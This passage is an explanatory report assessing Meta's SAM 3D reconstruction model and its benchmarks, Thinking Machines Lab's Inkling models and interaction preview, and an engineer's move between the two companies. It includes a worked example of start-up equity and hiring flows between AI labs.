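| + Second round of preference optimisation | 0.2344 |

After pretraining alone, SAM 3D performed worse than all six rivals. Its basic design follows one of them, TRELLIS, so the design alone unsurprisingly gave it no advantage. Its advantage came from the later training stages, mostly because of the data.

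In blind side-by-side comparisons, people preferred SAM 3D's reconstructions of objects by at least 5 to 1 and of complete scenes by 6 to 1.

SAM 3D also did well at placing objects. On Aria Digital Twin, a set of precisely measured indoor scenes, it placed 77% of objects to within a tenth of their diameter, by a measure that also penalises errors in shape. A combination of two existing programs, one for shape and one for position, reached 60%, so the practical gain was 17 percentage points. Chen and colleagues compare the 77% with 2% for an earlier system that estimates shape and position together, which is a weak baseline.

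### How far to trust the benchmark

Meta trained the model, commissioned the benchmark and ran the preference tests. This is common in the field, and the team had a fair reason to build a new test, because older ones mostly show a single object on a plain background or a room full of furniture. But the artists who made the test objects followed much the same process as those who made the shapes for the last part of training. A model that has learned how these artists fill in the unseen side of an object has an advantage on the test that may not carry over elsewhere.

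One of the team's own experiments adds to this concern, because leaving out the data engine's shapes lowered F1 only from 0.2344 to 0.2211. On this test, a small set of artists' shapes gave most of the benefit of the much larger set of chosen shapes. The artists' work may be better and aimed at harder cases, or the test may favour their style, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The other two rows of the comparison are also identical to results that the stage-by-stage table gives for differently trained models. At least one of the tables must therefore have a labelling error, so the result needs some caution.

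The conference version's table of training stages also lists the benchmark itself among the fine-tuning data, which would make the test worthless if it were true. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the text of that version describes a separate set of artists' shapes, and the revised paper names that set in the table.

On pictures of isolated objects, SAM 3D's lead nearly vanishes. The team tested it on 101 synthetic images with no true 3D shape to compare against, so they used two other AI models to measure how well each generated shape matched its picture. SAM 3D scored 0.1488 on one measure, behind TripoSG's 0.1529, and 0.3707 on the other, just ahead of TRELLIS's 0.3698. Chen and colleagues point out that TripoSG makes much more finely detailed meshes, which score higher on these measures. The systems' scores were also close together, so the measures may miss real differences.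 Still, the result fits SAM 3D's extra training, which used cluttered photographs with partly hidden objects and should help most on images like those.

### Limits

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the 64 × 64 × 64 grid is too coarse for some details. When a whole person has to fit in the grid, each hand gets only a few voxels and comes out distorted. A hand photographed on its own gets the full grid and looks much better.

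SAM 3D also reconstructs one object at a time and was not trained on how objects touch or support each other, so a reconstructed lamp can float above its table or sink into it. The second network adds texture without information about which way the object faces, so it sometimes puts the front texture of a round object on the side.

Outside researchers have run into the same problems. In the laboratory test, SAM 3D produced a convincing centrifuge bucket, but with more tube openings than the seven in the real one. A robot relying on the model could miss the opening.

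Size and distance are harder still when the model has only the photograph. *BOP-Refer* (2026), a benchmark for locating objects in 3D, ran SAM 3D without a point map or any information about the camera. The boxes around SAM 3D's objects were typically 2.6 times too large along each side, mostly because it placed the objects 1.9 times too far away. The test was harsh, since it also supplied rectangles instead of proper masks and measured only the boxes, but it shows how far off SAM 3D's placement can be without a good depth estimate. Meta's tests always supplied a point map, either measured or estimated. The point map made almost no difference to shape.

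### A test on buildings seen from above

*SAM 3D for 3D Object Reconstruction from Remote Sensing Images* (Yao, Mou and Li, 2025) tests the model on buildings in New York. The input images are steep-angle Google Earth renderings that imitate satellite photographs, so they show a lot of roof and very little wall. SAM 3D had no special training for such views. The researchers reconstructed six buildings with SAM 3D and with TRELLIS, rendered each result from three viewpoints and compared the renderings with reference images. They used FID and CMMD, which measure how much two sets of images differ, so lower scores are better.

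SAM 3D averaged about 8% lower than TRELLIS on FID and 18% lower on CMMD. Yao and colleagues conclude that it is the better model for single buildings, but their numbers support this only weakly. Without the fifth building, where TRELLIS did very badly, SAM 3D's lead on FID shrinks to about 2% and its lead on CMMD disappears. On the first building, TRELLIS had the clearly better FID, 208 against 241. Both measures also compare the statistics of image collections, and the collections here were only a handful of renderings. The sharper roofs the researchers describe in SAM 3D's output may be real, but six buildings are too few to establish a general advantage.

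They also reconstructed each building in a group separately, then put the buildings together. The layout was roughly right, but some buildings faced the wrong way, which they attribute to the texture problem Chen and colleagues had described.

### Successors and rivals in 2026

A year after its release, SAM 3D is a component of newer systems and a standard baseline for them. *Fast-SAM3D* (2026) speeds it up. *Scene-SAM3D* (2026) combines several views of a room without retraining the model. In its comparisons, some methods designed for multiple views did not consistently beat SAM 3D working from a single view, because SAM 3D is good at filling in hidden parts. The same comparisons also showed floating and colliding furniture.

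*Reconstruction by Generation* (2026) introduces a rival system, RecGen, that placed 29 of 33 test objects more accurately than SAM 3D and matched the shape more closely on 26. SAM 3D's errors grew substantially as more of the object was hidden, while RecGen's grew slowly. This seems to contradict *Scene-SAM3D*, but the two papers compared SAM 3D with different systems on different data, so it can be better than older systems at handling hidden parts and still be worse than RecGen.

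Unusual viewpoints may be another weakness. *Infer3D* (2026) shows flattened or incomplete shapes that SAM 3D produced from pictures of objects in odd orientations. These are selected failures, however, and SAM 3D's average scores in the paper's test were about the same for odd orientations as for normal ones. Both averages were low, partly because the model got the colours wrong.

Other groups are working on entire scenes. *FIRE3D* (2026) finds and reconstructs every object in a scene without anyone having to click on each one. *Building Rome from a Single Image* (2026) compares its method with seven recent systems for reconstructing a scene from one picture, and SAM 3D isn't among them. Only one of the seven builds the scene from separate objects, as SAM 3D does.

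SAM 3D's comparisons with TRELLIS are also out of date. At CVPR in June 2026, a new method for generating 3D objects won the award for best student paper. Jianfeng Xiang, who had led the work on TRELLIS, also led the team behind the new method. Wang had already left Meta when CVPR (2026) announced that SAM 3D had received one of two honourable mentions for best paper, out of 4,089 accepted papers.

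### Who did what

The honourable mention went to 22 authors, four of them project leads. Wang's name comes seventh only because the core contributors, who share equal credit, appear in alphabetical order. Meta's public download page for the model, *SAM 3D Objects* (2025), lists them the same way. For SAM 3, Carion, Gustafson and colleagues put the names within each group in random order, so a name's position in its group doesn't show how much that person contributed either.

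The SAM 3D paper does not describe each author's part in the work, so Wang's role is uncertain. Wang could well have worked on the data engine, which resembles Wang's 2022 segmentation method with people added to check the results. But Matt Feiszli, a project lead, was also a co-author of the 2022 paper, and other core contributors had experience with large labelling projects, including Hao Tang and Kevin Liang, who had led *EgoTracks*.

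The author list also leaves out many people. The acknowledgements thank thirteen members of a data operations team by name, as well as engineers who built the data pipeline and one who worked on the model's efficiency. The artists and the workers who compared millions of shapes are not named, although their work seems to account for much of the model's lead, judging by the table of training stages.

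## What Thinking Machines Lab builds and where perception fits

Thinking Machines Lab had released no model of its own when Wang joined. By the end of November 2026, it had previewed a model that takes in video and audio while generating speech, and released four others that accept images. None of the five produces masks or reconstructs objects as the Segment Anything models do, so Wang's experience fits some of this work much better than the rest.

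### Tinker

Customers of Tinker, the fine-tuning service Thinking Machines Lab was selling when Wang arrived, write an ordinary training loop in Python. The loop fetches examples, measures the model's errors on them, adjusts the weights and repeats. According to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026), the company's sample programs also cover distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one, and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well.

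Razzaq (2025) reported in *Thinking Machines Lab Makes Tinker Generally Available* that Tinker began accepting images in December 2025 through Qwen3-VL, a family of vision-language models from the Chinese company Alibaba. A manufacturer could, for example, upload photographs of its parts with the correct inspection result for each, and get back a version of the model adapted to those parts. Alibaba had already trained the model to interpret pictures in general, which was the harder work.

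Since July, customers have also been able to fine-tune the company's own models. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the company asked its model to fine-tune itself never to use the letter "e". The model wrote the test and the training examples, ran the job through Tinker and loaded the new weights.

### The interaction model

Most chat models take turns with the user, waiting while the user types or speaks and taking in nothing new while they answer. Voice products usually work around this with a separate, simpler program that detects when the speaker has finished. In one failure that Thinking Machines Lab describes, a user asks for a count of their push-ups, and the product answers "Sure thing!" but then stays silent because it is waiting for a spoken cue.

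The company's research preview of 11 May 2026, TML-Interaction-Small, does away with these turns. It divides time into *micro-turns* of 200 milliseconds, or five per second. Counting push-ups would go roughly like this:

1. The user's device sends the latest 200 milliseconds of sound and video, along with anything the user has typed.
2. A light processing step converts the sound into numbers for how strong each band of pitch is. The program cuts the picture into patches of 40 by 40 pixels, and a small network turns each patch into a list of numbers.
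3. These pieces join one long sequence that already contains the earlier micro-turns and the model's own output. From this sequence, the main network generates the next 200 milliseconds of output, which could be the word "seven" or just silence.
4. The server keeps the sequence in the graphics chips' memory, so it only has to add the next slice to the end.

Since new input keeps arriving while the model speaks, it can translate someone who is still talking, or interrupt when it notices a mistake.

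A fifth of a second is too short to work through a hard question, so the interaction model passes such questions to a slower background model, together with the whole conversation so far. The background model can reason at length, search the web and use other tools. Meanwhile, the interaction model keeps talking to the user and brings in the results at a suitable moment. On BigBench Audio, a set of spoken reasoning questions, the interaction model scored 75.7% alone and 96.5% with the background model.

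The second step in the list differs most from the systems Wang had worked on. Many models pass pictures through an encoder, a large network that has already learned to summarise images. SAM 3D uses one called DINOv2. Thinking Machines Lab doesn't use a pretrained encoder. It trains the small patch network and the main network together from scratch, an approach it calls *encoder-free early fusion*, though the patch network is itself a small encoder. The main network gets something close to the raw picture, so it can learn to use details that a pretrained encoder might lose, but it has to learn everything about images from its own training data.

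The output side has more in common with SAM 3D. The preview generates speech by flow matching, the method SAM 3D uses to generate shapes.

### How well the preview works

The company compared the preview with six real-time systems from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, counting different reasoning settings of the same model separately.

| Test | What it measures | TML-Interaction-Small | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
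| FD-bench V1 | Delay before replying | 0.40 s | 0.57 s |
| FD-bench V1.5 | Handling of interruptions and background speech | 77.8 | 54.3 |
| Audio MultiChallenge | Reasoning and following instructions in speech | 43.4% | 48.5% |
| BigBench Audio | Spoken reasoning questions | 96.5% (with background model) | 96.6% |
| QIVD | Spoken questions about a video | 54.0% | 59.0% |

The preview's clearest advantage is in timing, particularly in deciding when to speak. Only OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2.0, at its highest reasoning setting, beat it on Audio MultiChallenge, and that system took 1.63 seconds to reply. The preview was relatively weak at understanding what the camera showed. Five of the six rivals did better on QIVD, the only test in this comparison that uses video.

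The company also adapted three video tests to measure whether a model speaks up when something happens on screen. In one, the model counts repeated movements aloud and passes if it is off by no more than one. In another, it has to say "start" and "stop" as a person begins and ends an action. The score is the time shared by the action and the interval the model marks, divided by the total time the two cover. If the action lasts from second 4 to second 10 and the model marks seconds 5 to 11, they share five seconds out of seven, which scores about 0.71. In the third, the model gets a question whose answer appears partway through the video.

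According to Thinking Machines Lab, no existing model could do any of these tasks meaningfully, and the rivals it tested stayed silent or answered wrongly. This is good evidence of a new ability but weaker evidence about vision, because those rivals respond only to spoken turns, so the tests don't show how much of the video they understood. The QIVD results suggest that several of them understand video at least as well as the lab's model when someone asks a question.

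The company acknowledges very long sessions are still difficult. An hour contains 18,000 micro-turns. If each added a small picture of 400 by 400 pixels, or 100 patches, the pictures alone would total 1.8 million patches. The preview also needs a reliable internet connection. The model has 276 billion parameters and uses 12 billion at a time. In May, the company's larger models were too slow for live conversation.

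### Inkling and Inkling-Small

Inkling, the company's first full release, came out on 15 July 2026. It has 975 billion parameters but uses 41 billion of them for each token, the small unit of text, image or sound that a model processes. This design is called a *mixture of experts*. Each mixture-of-experts layer has 256 blocks from which a router chooses six for each token, in addition to two that always run. The company trained Inkling on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, sound and video.

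Inkling takes in pictures and sound much as the preview does, but it outputs only text. Its support for video is less clear. The network that handles patches has a time dimension, so it can represent a sequence of frames, but the company's model card lists only text, images and audio as inputs. Hugging Face expected the video feature to be useful after fine-tuning but had not tested it.

Inkling was a base for customers to adapt, and the company acknowledged at its release that stronger models existed. Constantin (2026) described it the same way in *Thinking Machines Inkling*. Inkling-Small followed on 30 July. It is the same size as the interaction preview and handles images and sound similarly, so the two may well share a base model.

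The Inkling model card and Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) include scores on image and sound tests. MMMU Pro has university-level questions about diagrams and other images, CharXiv has reasoning questions about charts in scientific papers, and MMAU has questions about sound. A dash means the cards give no score.

| Model | MMMU Pro | CharXiv | MMAU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 73.5% | 78.1% | 77.2% |
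| Inkling-Small | 74.0% | 77.4% | 77.0% |
| MiMo V2.5 (open weights) | 75.4% | 81.0% | 73.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 (open weights) | 79.0% | 80.4% | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79.0% | 70.0% | 75.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 84.2% | 86.5% | – |

Both Inkling models trail every rival in the table on MMMU Pro, and all but Flash-Lite on charts. The large Inkling model is almost no better than the small one on images, but the company trained Inkling-Small later and with an improved mix of data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Both models do better with sound. Inkling-Small scored 54.9% on the Audio MC test, against 33.6% for Flash-Lite and 30.4% for MiMo V2.5.

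Hugging Face also tried Inkling informally on five photographed questions, including a physics problem in Turkish and the ingredients list of a supplement. The model answered all five at its "high" reasoning setting, but failed on an infographic about Arctic warming at the medium and maximum settings. It usually first wrote out the text in the picture, then described the image and considered the possible answers in words. It handled recordings similarly, transcribing them first. Letting it reason for longer improved its reasoning but did not help it perceive audio more accurately.

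### The second generation

Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (5 November 2026) presents a model with 594 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. The model accepts text and images but not sound, according to an independent test, Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026). It scored 31 on the tester's general index, 18 points above Inkling-Small and level with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. This was well below the score of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which had taken first place a week earlier.

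Inkling 2 Small can write code that produces a picture, look at the result and revise the code. In one company demonstration, it built a city simulator this way, generating every building and car with code instead of using ready-made models.

Artificial Analysis measured a related ability with AA-3D, which uses Elo ratings to compare how well models make interactive 3D scenes. Inkling 2 Small scored 1021, against 583 for the first Inkling, 966 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 1033 for Muse Spark 1.3, from Wang's former employer, Meta. On the usual Elo scale, Inkling 2 Small's 438-point lead over the first Inkling means winning about 93% of direct comparisons, while Muse Spark's 12-point lead over Inkling 2 Small means nearly even odds. On a test of creating videos with code, Inkling 2 Small scored 1020, up from the first Inkling's 467. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored higher than Inkling 2 Small on both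 tests.

The company kept the weights closed until outside testers finished checking the model's safety. By 13 November, ModelIndex's *Inkling 2 Small API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed it as an open-weights model with five providers. If that listing is right, the model became the highest-scoring open-weights model from outside China on Artificial Analysis's early November rankings.

Inkling 2 Mini followed on 20 November (Thinking Machines Lab, *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini*, 2026). It has 26.4 billion parameters and takes up about 20 gigabytes of memory, so it can run on a good laptop. It runs its middle layers three times for every token, which adds computation without adding weights. In tests on a research version of the model, extra passes improved reasoning but not scores on questions that depend on stored knowledge, including questions about pictures.

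Mini also accepts text and images. Ollama's *inkling-2-mini*, a download page for people who run models on their own computers, lists scores of 92.8% on a test of reading documents and 76.5% on ScreenSpot Pro, a test of finding things on a screen. With these abilities, a model can operate ordinary software by looking at the screen and clicking.

### Computing supply

Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling-Small on Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 systems, according to its *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026). Each system is a rack of 72 Blackwell-generation graphics chips with very fast links between them. The company had also written software for Blackwell chips to speed up the interaction preview. These statements don't cover how much of this hardware the company has or on what terms.

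The published figures do allow a rough estimate of how much computation Inkling took. Thinking Machines Lab estimates the cost of running its models at two operations per active parameter per token. Training takes about three times as much, because the program also has to calculate how to adjust the weights. For Inkling this gives

6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations

This covers only the initial training, not the later reinforcement learning, failed experiments or customers' jobs on Tinker. Even running Inkling at full precision requires eight of Nvidia's B300 chips or sixteen of the older H200s.

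### Two meanings of perception

In Wang's published work, perception usually produces a measurement of the scene, such as a mask, an object's path through a video, or a 3D shape. Researchers can compare it with the right answer pixel by pixel or point by point. For Inkling, perception is a step towards tasks such as answering a question or fixing a program, and most of its tests grade only the final answer. A model can correctly answer that a cup is behind a spoon without being able to trace the cup's edge, while SAM 3D can reconstruct the cup but can't answer a question about it.

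The two kinds overlap in places. ScreenSpot Pro requires a model to give a location, and the first Segment Anything models turn a click at a location on a photograph into a mask. Counting push-ups requires following a body through time. The 3D work has less in common than it appears to, because Inkling 2 Small can invent a plausible city, while SAM 3D has to recover the shape and position of an object in a particular photograph.

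### What carries over from Wang's work

Wang's experience with video is probably the closest match. *EgoTracks* dealt with objects that leave a wearable camera's view and come back. A live assistant with a camera faces the same problem when a user asks where they put their keys. It can't hold every frame indefinitely, so it needs a way to decide what to remember. The company lists long sessions as unfinished work.

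Wang's experience building tests should carry over too. Wang co-authored two datasets, UVO and *EgoTracks*, to fill gaps in existing tests. Thinking Machines Lab sees a similar gap in tests of real-time interaction and has asked outside researchers to contribute new ones.

Gradient-Blending, from Wang's 2019 paper, applies less directly. It sets each input's weight partly by how much that input overfits, which suits a network that trains on the same clips many times. In a training run as large as Inkling's, the model probably sees much of its data only once or a few times. With so little overfitting to measure, the formula would give huge, unstable weights. Measuring each input separately is still useful, and would show differences like the gap between the Inkling models' results on sound and on images. That gap could still come from the data, the design or the company's priorities.

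SAM 3D has clearer parallels. It was trained in stages, and its team worked on speeding up flow matching, which the interaction preview has to use to generate speech within a fraction of a second. Wang's share of that work is unknown, so the team's skills may not be Wang's own.

Much of the specialised machinery has no obvious use in these models. The models have no output layer for masks, voxels or meshes, and their encoder-free design leaves little room for a separate vision network. Wang has also published little on the areas where the company reports much of its recent progress, such as reinforcement learning on long coding tasks. But some of Wang's 2025 papers combined vision with language models, so the change of field is smaller than SAM 3D alone would suggest.

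None of this shows what Wang has done since arriving, or whether Wang contributed to any particular model. Like the earlier releases, the announcements of Inkling-Small and the two Inkling 2 models name only the company as author, and the Inkling-Small card lists no individuals. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found the Inkling card much shorter than is usual for American AI companies. Wang had the most time to contribute to the Inkling 2 models, which came out about seven months after the move.

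## Salary, shares and the value of a stake

Neither Wang's pay at Meta nor the terms of the new job are public, so outsiders can't tell whether the move brought a raise or a pay cut. Engineers who leave a company like Meta for one like Thinking Machines Lab generally give up shares they could sell on any trading day for a stake that may one day be worth several times as much or nothing.

### What an offer consists of

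*Salary* is the fixed cash part of pay. For senior engineers at large technology companies, it is often smaller than the part paid in shares.

*Restricted stock* is shares that a company promises an engineer and hands over in instalments, as long as the engineer still works there. Meta is publicly traded, so its staff can sell each instalment at the market price. A grant worth $2.4 million over four years brings in about $600,000 a year if the share price stays the same, and $360,000 a year if it falls by 40%.

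*Vesting* means earning the shares over time. Start-ups commonly use a four-year schedule in which nothing vests during the first year, so someone who leaves after eleven months gets no shares. An engineer who leaves a listed company loses any unvested shares. After eight years there can still be many of these, because large employers usually grant more every year.

Start-ups often give *options* instead of shares. An option is the right to buy a share later at a price fixed now, the *strike price*. If the strike price is $5 and the share is eventually worth $20, the holder gains $15. If the share is worth $3, the holder doesn't buy. American companies usually set the strike price at an appraiser's estimate of what an ordinary share is worth. The estimate can be far below what investors have just paid, because investors' shares have extra rights.

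One of those rights is the *liquidation preference*, which lets investors take their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything if the company is sold. In the common version, each investor takes either the original investment or the share of the proceeds they would get as an ordinary shareholder, whichever is larger.

*Dilution* is the fall in existing shareholders' percentage of a company when it issues new shares. It doesn't necessarily make them poorer, since the company receives money for the new shares.

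Options in a private company are also hard to turn into cash. The holder usually has to wait for the company to be sold or listed on a stock market, or for investors to offer to buy shares from staff. Someone who quits often has about three months to buy their vested shares or lose the right to, and may owe tax on a paper gain if they buy.

### What investors have paid, and what they have discussed

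Investors first valued Thinking Machines Lab in mid-2025, at $10 billion before counting the nearly $2 billion they were putting in, according to Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025). The $12 billion valuation also reported in the press includes that money. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round. It was a record for a seed round (a start-up's first large fundraising), and the company had not yet released a product, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

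By November 2025 the company was in talks to raise money at a much higher valuation, but they did not lead to a deal. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Thinking Machines Aims to Quadruple Valuation to $60 Billion* cites a Bloomberg report of early talks at $50 billion to $60 billion. The company wanted to raise up to $5 billion, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab reportedly seeks up to 5 billion dollars*.

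Nvidia then invested in the lab in March 2026, the month before Wang's move. Thinking Machines Lab (2026) called the investment "significant" but gave no amount. It was part of a partnership to install at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's next generation of computing systems, starting in early 2027. According to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia makes ‘significant’ investment in Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines* (2026), Thinking Machines will buy billions of dollars' worth of hardware from Nvidia under the deal, and it was unclear whether the investment had changed the $12 billion valuation. When Wang moved in April, the last publicly known valuation was nine months old, and a much higher one had just fallen through.

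In September, The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* initially reported new talks for a round of at least $1 billion, at a valuation of at least $40 billion before the new money. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) explains that The Information later revised the amount up to between $5 billion and $6 billion, with about half coming from Nvidia. Most other outlets had already repeated the lower figure. The details came from Andreessen Horowitz, which had been briefing its own investors. The firm is therefore fairly well informed, but it owns part of Thinking Machines Lab and benefits from a high price. According to Forkast (2026), it was unclear whether Nvidia's money was part of the total or came on top of it.

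In early November, Business Insider reported that the company was close to raising $5 billion at a $40 billion valuation, or about $45 billion including the new money. According to Realiteti's *Mira Murati drejt një tjetër suksesi* (2026), an Albanian-language summary of the report, Accel, an investor since the seed round, was leading the deal, which could close soon. In early December, nobody had yet publicly confirmed that the round had closed, and its final terms are unknown. Sacra's *Thinking Machines*, a company profile that covers events up to at least 5 November, still lists $2 billion raised and a $12 billion valuation. This is weak evidence that the deal was still open, because such profiles are often out of date, and this one's total doesn't seem to include Nvidia's March investment either.

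### A 0.02% stake, worked through

Suppose an engineer joins when the company is worth $12 billion and receives options on 0.02% of it. The size of this stake is invented, and so is everything else about the engineer. At the price investors paid, the shares would be worth

0.0002 × $12 billion = $2.4 million

The company then raises $5 billion at $40 billion before the new money. The existing shareholders now own 40/45 of a company worth $45 billion, so the engineer's share shrinks to

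0.02% × 40/45 ≈ 0.0178%

and its value on paper becomes

0.000178 × $45 billion ≈ $8 million

The engineer has lost no money from the smaller percentage, since 0.02% of $40 billion is also $8 million. Shares issued between the two rounds, for instance to Nvidia in March or to newly hired staff, would reduce that amount. If those shares came to 10% of the existing total, the stake would be worth about $7.3 million.

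The engineer also has to pay the strike price. If the appraiser valued ordinary shares at a quarter of what investors paid, buying the whole stake costs $600,000, which leaves a paper gain of $7.4 million. After one year only a quarter of the options have vested, so the paper gain on those is $1.85 million before tax.

In a sale, the engineer's shares may be worth less than the investors' shares, although the estimates above treat them as equal. If the seed investors and the new investors both have ordinary liquidation preferences, they can claim $2 billion and $5 billion respectively before anyone else is paid. If a buyer offered $7 billion, the new investors would take back their $5 billion, because their one-ninth stake would bring them only about $0.8 billion if they shared in the proceeds. The seed investors would take the other $2 billion, leaving nothing for the ordinary shares and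 making the engineer's options worthless.

At higher prices the preferences matter less:

| Sale price | 0.0178% of the price | What the stake would actually receive | After paying the strike price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7 billion | $1.24 million | $0 | $0 |
| $10 billion | $1.78 million | $0.72 million | $0.12 million |
| $20 billion | $3.56 million | $3.0 million | $2.4 million |
| $45 billion | $8.0 million | $8.0 million | $7.4 million |

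In a $20 billion sale, the seed investors would make more by giving up their liquidation preference and sharing in the proceeds. The new investors would still take their $5 billion first, because sharing in the proceeds would pay them less at any price below $45 billion.

The same $7 billion sale before the new round would have brought the engineer about $1.2 million, because investors would have taken out only the $2 billion of seed money first. Raising money at a high valuation more than triples the stake's value on paper, but it also raises the sale price at which the stake becomes worthless. The $5 billion in new cash should make a low sale price less likely, though an AI company can spend that much quickly on computing. Besides the Nvidia hardware, Axios mentions a reported multibillion-dollar deal with Google's cloud business. Bills of that size may lead to more fundraising, with more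 dilution and more preferences.

The real terms could be better or worse for staff than these. Nvidia's March investment probably came with its own preference, which would push the threshold above $7 billion. But investors usually give up their preferences when a company goes public, so the simple percentage is about right after a successful listing.

Ordinary shareholders also have little say in whether the company is sold. Founders of sought-after start-ups often hold shares with extra votes, and Murati's control may be unusual even by that standard, according to Palazzolo and Mascarenhas in *Thinking Machines Lab CEO Has Unusual Control in Andreessen-Led Deal*. An engineer who wanted to cash out probably couldn't have done much when Murati reportedly turned down Meta's offer to buy the company.

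### What Meta has reportedly offered

Meta has offered some researchers far more than the stake in this example is worth. Wired reported in July 2025 that Meta had approached more than a dozen people at Thinking Machines Lab, which then had about 50 staff. One offer was worth more than $1 billion over several years, and others were worth $200 million to $500 million over four. A Meta spokesperson said the company had made offers to only a handful of people there, and that one was sizable but the details were wrong.

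The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that Andrew Tulloch, a Thinking Machines co-founder who later joined Meta, had turned down a package from Meta worth up to $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta called the description "inaccurate and ridiculous" and said the value of any package depended on Meta's share price rising.

The two accounts are closer than they sound. The Journal had presented $1.5 billion as a maximum that required top bonuses and an exceptional rise in Meta's shares, so the guaranteed part could have been a small fraction of it. Meta denied that the description was accurate but didn't give another number, so the offer could still have been very large. The terms Tulloch accepted that October are unknown and may have been quite different. Tulloch was reportedly leaving Meta again within a year, too soon to have earned most of a package spread over six years.

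Ordinary pay is far below these figures. Meta reported that its median employee received $417,400 in total in 2024. Spread evenly over six years, $1.5 billion is $250 million a year, or about 600 times as much. Business Insider found base salaries of $450,000 to $500,000 at Thinking Machines Lab in visa filings from early 2025, but these covered only four people and left out shares.

Wang's last public title was research engineer, and no report links Wang to an offer of the size Tulloch is said to have received. A reasonable guess for an experienced engineer in this position is therefore closer to the invented example than to the headline figures. The range is still wide, since a 0.1% stake would be worth five times as much as a 0.02% stake.

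### Does money explain such moves?

It is easy to look at these sums and conclude that people change AI companies for the money. For a particular engineer, that explanation needs three things to be true:

1. The new job offered more than the old one.
2. The engineer thought so too, after allowing for the risk.
3. The engineer would have stayed if the money had been the same.

Someone moving from Meta to a start-up may well fail the first condition. The salary could be similar, but the engineer swaps shares with a market price for options without one. Suppose the engineer in the example gives up $2.4 million of unvested Meta stock, and the options end up worth either $7.4 million or nothing. The options are then worth more on average only if they have more than a 32% chance of paying out. Most people would want better odds, because losing several years' share income hurts more than an equal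 gain helps. A larger stake would lower the odds needed, but outsiders don't know the size of the stake.

The second condition depends on what the engineer could have known at the time. The $40 billion talks became public about five months after Wang moved. Investors had discussed a price of $50 billion in November, which was a reason for optimism, but by April 2026 they hadn't paid it, and three members of the founding team had just left for OpenAI. Two well-informed engineers could have valued the same options very differently, and the later rise in the price doesn't show that either expected it.

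The third condition is the hardest to test, because it concerns what someone would have done under different terms. Wired reported that none of the people Meta approached at Thinking Machines Lab had accepted by late July 2025, despite the sums offered. These refusals don't clearly show that they cared about something other than money, because some of them held large stakes in their own company. A co-founder with 1% would have had $120 million on paper at the seed valuation, and $500 million at the price under discussion that November, which is as much as most of the reported offers. Turning Meta down could therefore have been the more profitable choice. Some of the founding team later went to Meta, so the early refusals weren't final.

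People's own accounts of their decisions offer better evidence for other motives. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who later helped start Thinking Machines Lab, left OpenAI for its rival Anthropic in August 2024. Schulman publicly explained the move as a wish to focus on AI alignment, return to hands-on technical work and do research alongside people interested in the same problems. Such statements deserve some caution, since people rarely cite better pay when they announce a new job. Still, Schulman left Anthropic after about half a year, before a typical start-up's first shares would vest. Leaving that early would be odd for someone motivated only by money, unless the next offer was better still.

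The departures from Thinking Machines Lab in January 2026 also seem to have involved a dispute about control. According to Contrary Research's *Thinking Machines Lab*, a profile from the research arm of an investment firm, three people told Murati they were unhappy with the company's direction and proposed that Barret Zoph, the chief technology officer, have the final say on technical decisions. This supports the case that research direction and autonomy were motives for leaving. But the three had already been talking to OpenAI and Meta about joining together, so they were also considering other employers when they complained. They left a company whose valuation had seemed about to quadruple. That suggests money wasn't their only motive only if their new employers didn't make up the difference, and nobody has published those terms.

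Research on scientists outside AI gives a rough idea of how much people value such things. Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) compared the job offers that each biologist received at the end of postdoctoral training. The best scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom, so comparing offers to different people can hide any trade-off between the two. Among offers to the same biologist, employers that let scientists publish and follow their own research agenda tended to offer less money, and some scientists evidently accept lower pay for that freedom.

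In *Not All Scientists Pay to Be Scientists*, Henry Sauermann and Michael Roach (2014) surveyed more than 1,400 doctoral students in science and engineering about industrial jobs that did or did not allow publishing. The extra pay the students wanted for giving up publishing varied widely, so an average wouldn't reveal much about one engineer, even if someone repeated the survey at today's AI companies. Both studies also concern ordinary salaries, and a person who would give up a fifth of their pay to choose their own projects might not give up $100 million.

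In AI, the motives are also hard to separate because research needs so much computing. A lab with more money can give each researcher more chips and larger experiments, so someone who joins a rich company for the research is responding to the company's money, though not to their own pay. Shares tie the motives together even more closely, because an engineer who believes that a start-up has chosen the right research direction has reason both to want to work there and to expect its shares to rise. Seeing the engineer turn down a better-paid offer would be the clearest way to tell the motives apart, but no such offer to Wang is on record.

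## Counting moves between Meta and Thinking Machines Lab

By April 2026, most headlines about the two companies were about Meta hiring people from Thinking Machines Lab, but Wang moved in the other direction. The published totals count different people over different periods, so it is harder than the headlines suggest to tell which company gained more people from the other.

### The terms

A company *poaches* when it approaches a rival's employees and persuades them to switch. Hiring an engineer who applied unprompted, or one the rival has just dismissed, isn't poaching. *Ordinary turnover* is the steady loss of staff, for whatever reasons, that every company has.

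*Gross flow* is the total number of moves between two companies, and *net flow* is the difference between the totals in each direction. If five people leave A for B and two leave B for A, the gross flow is seven and the net flow is three towards B.

A *retention rate* is the share of a group still at a company after a set time, so it means little unless the group and the period are clear.

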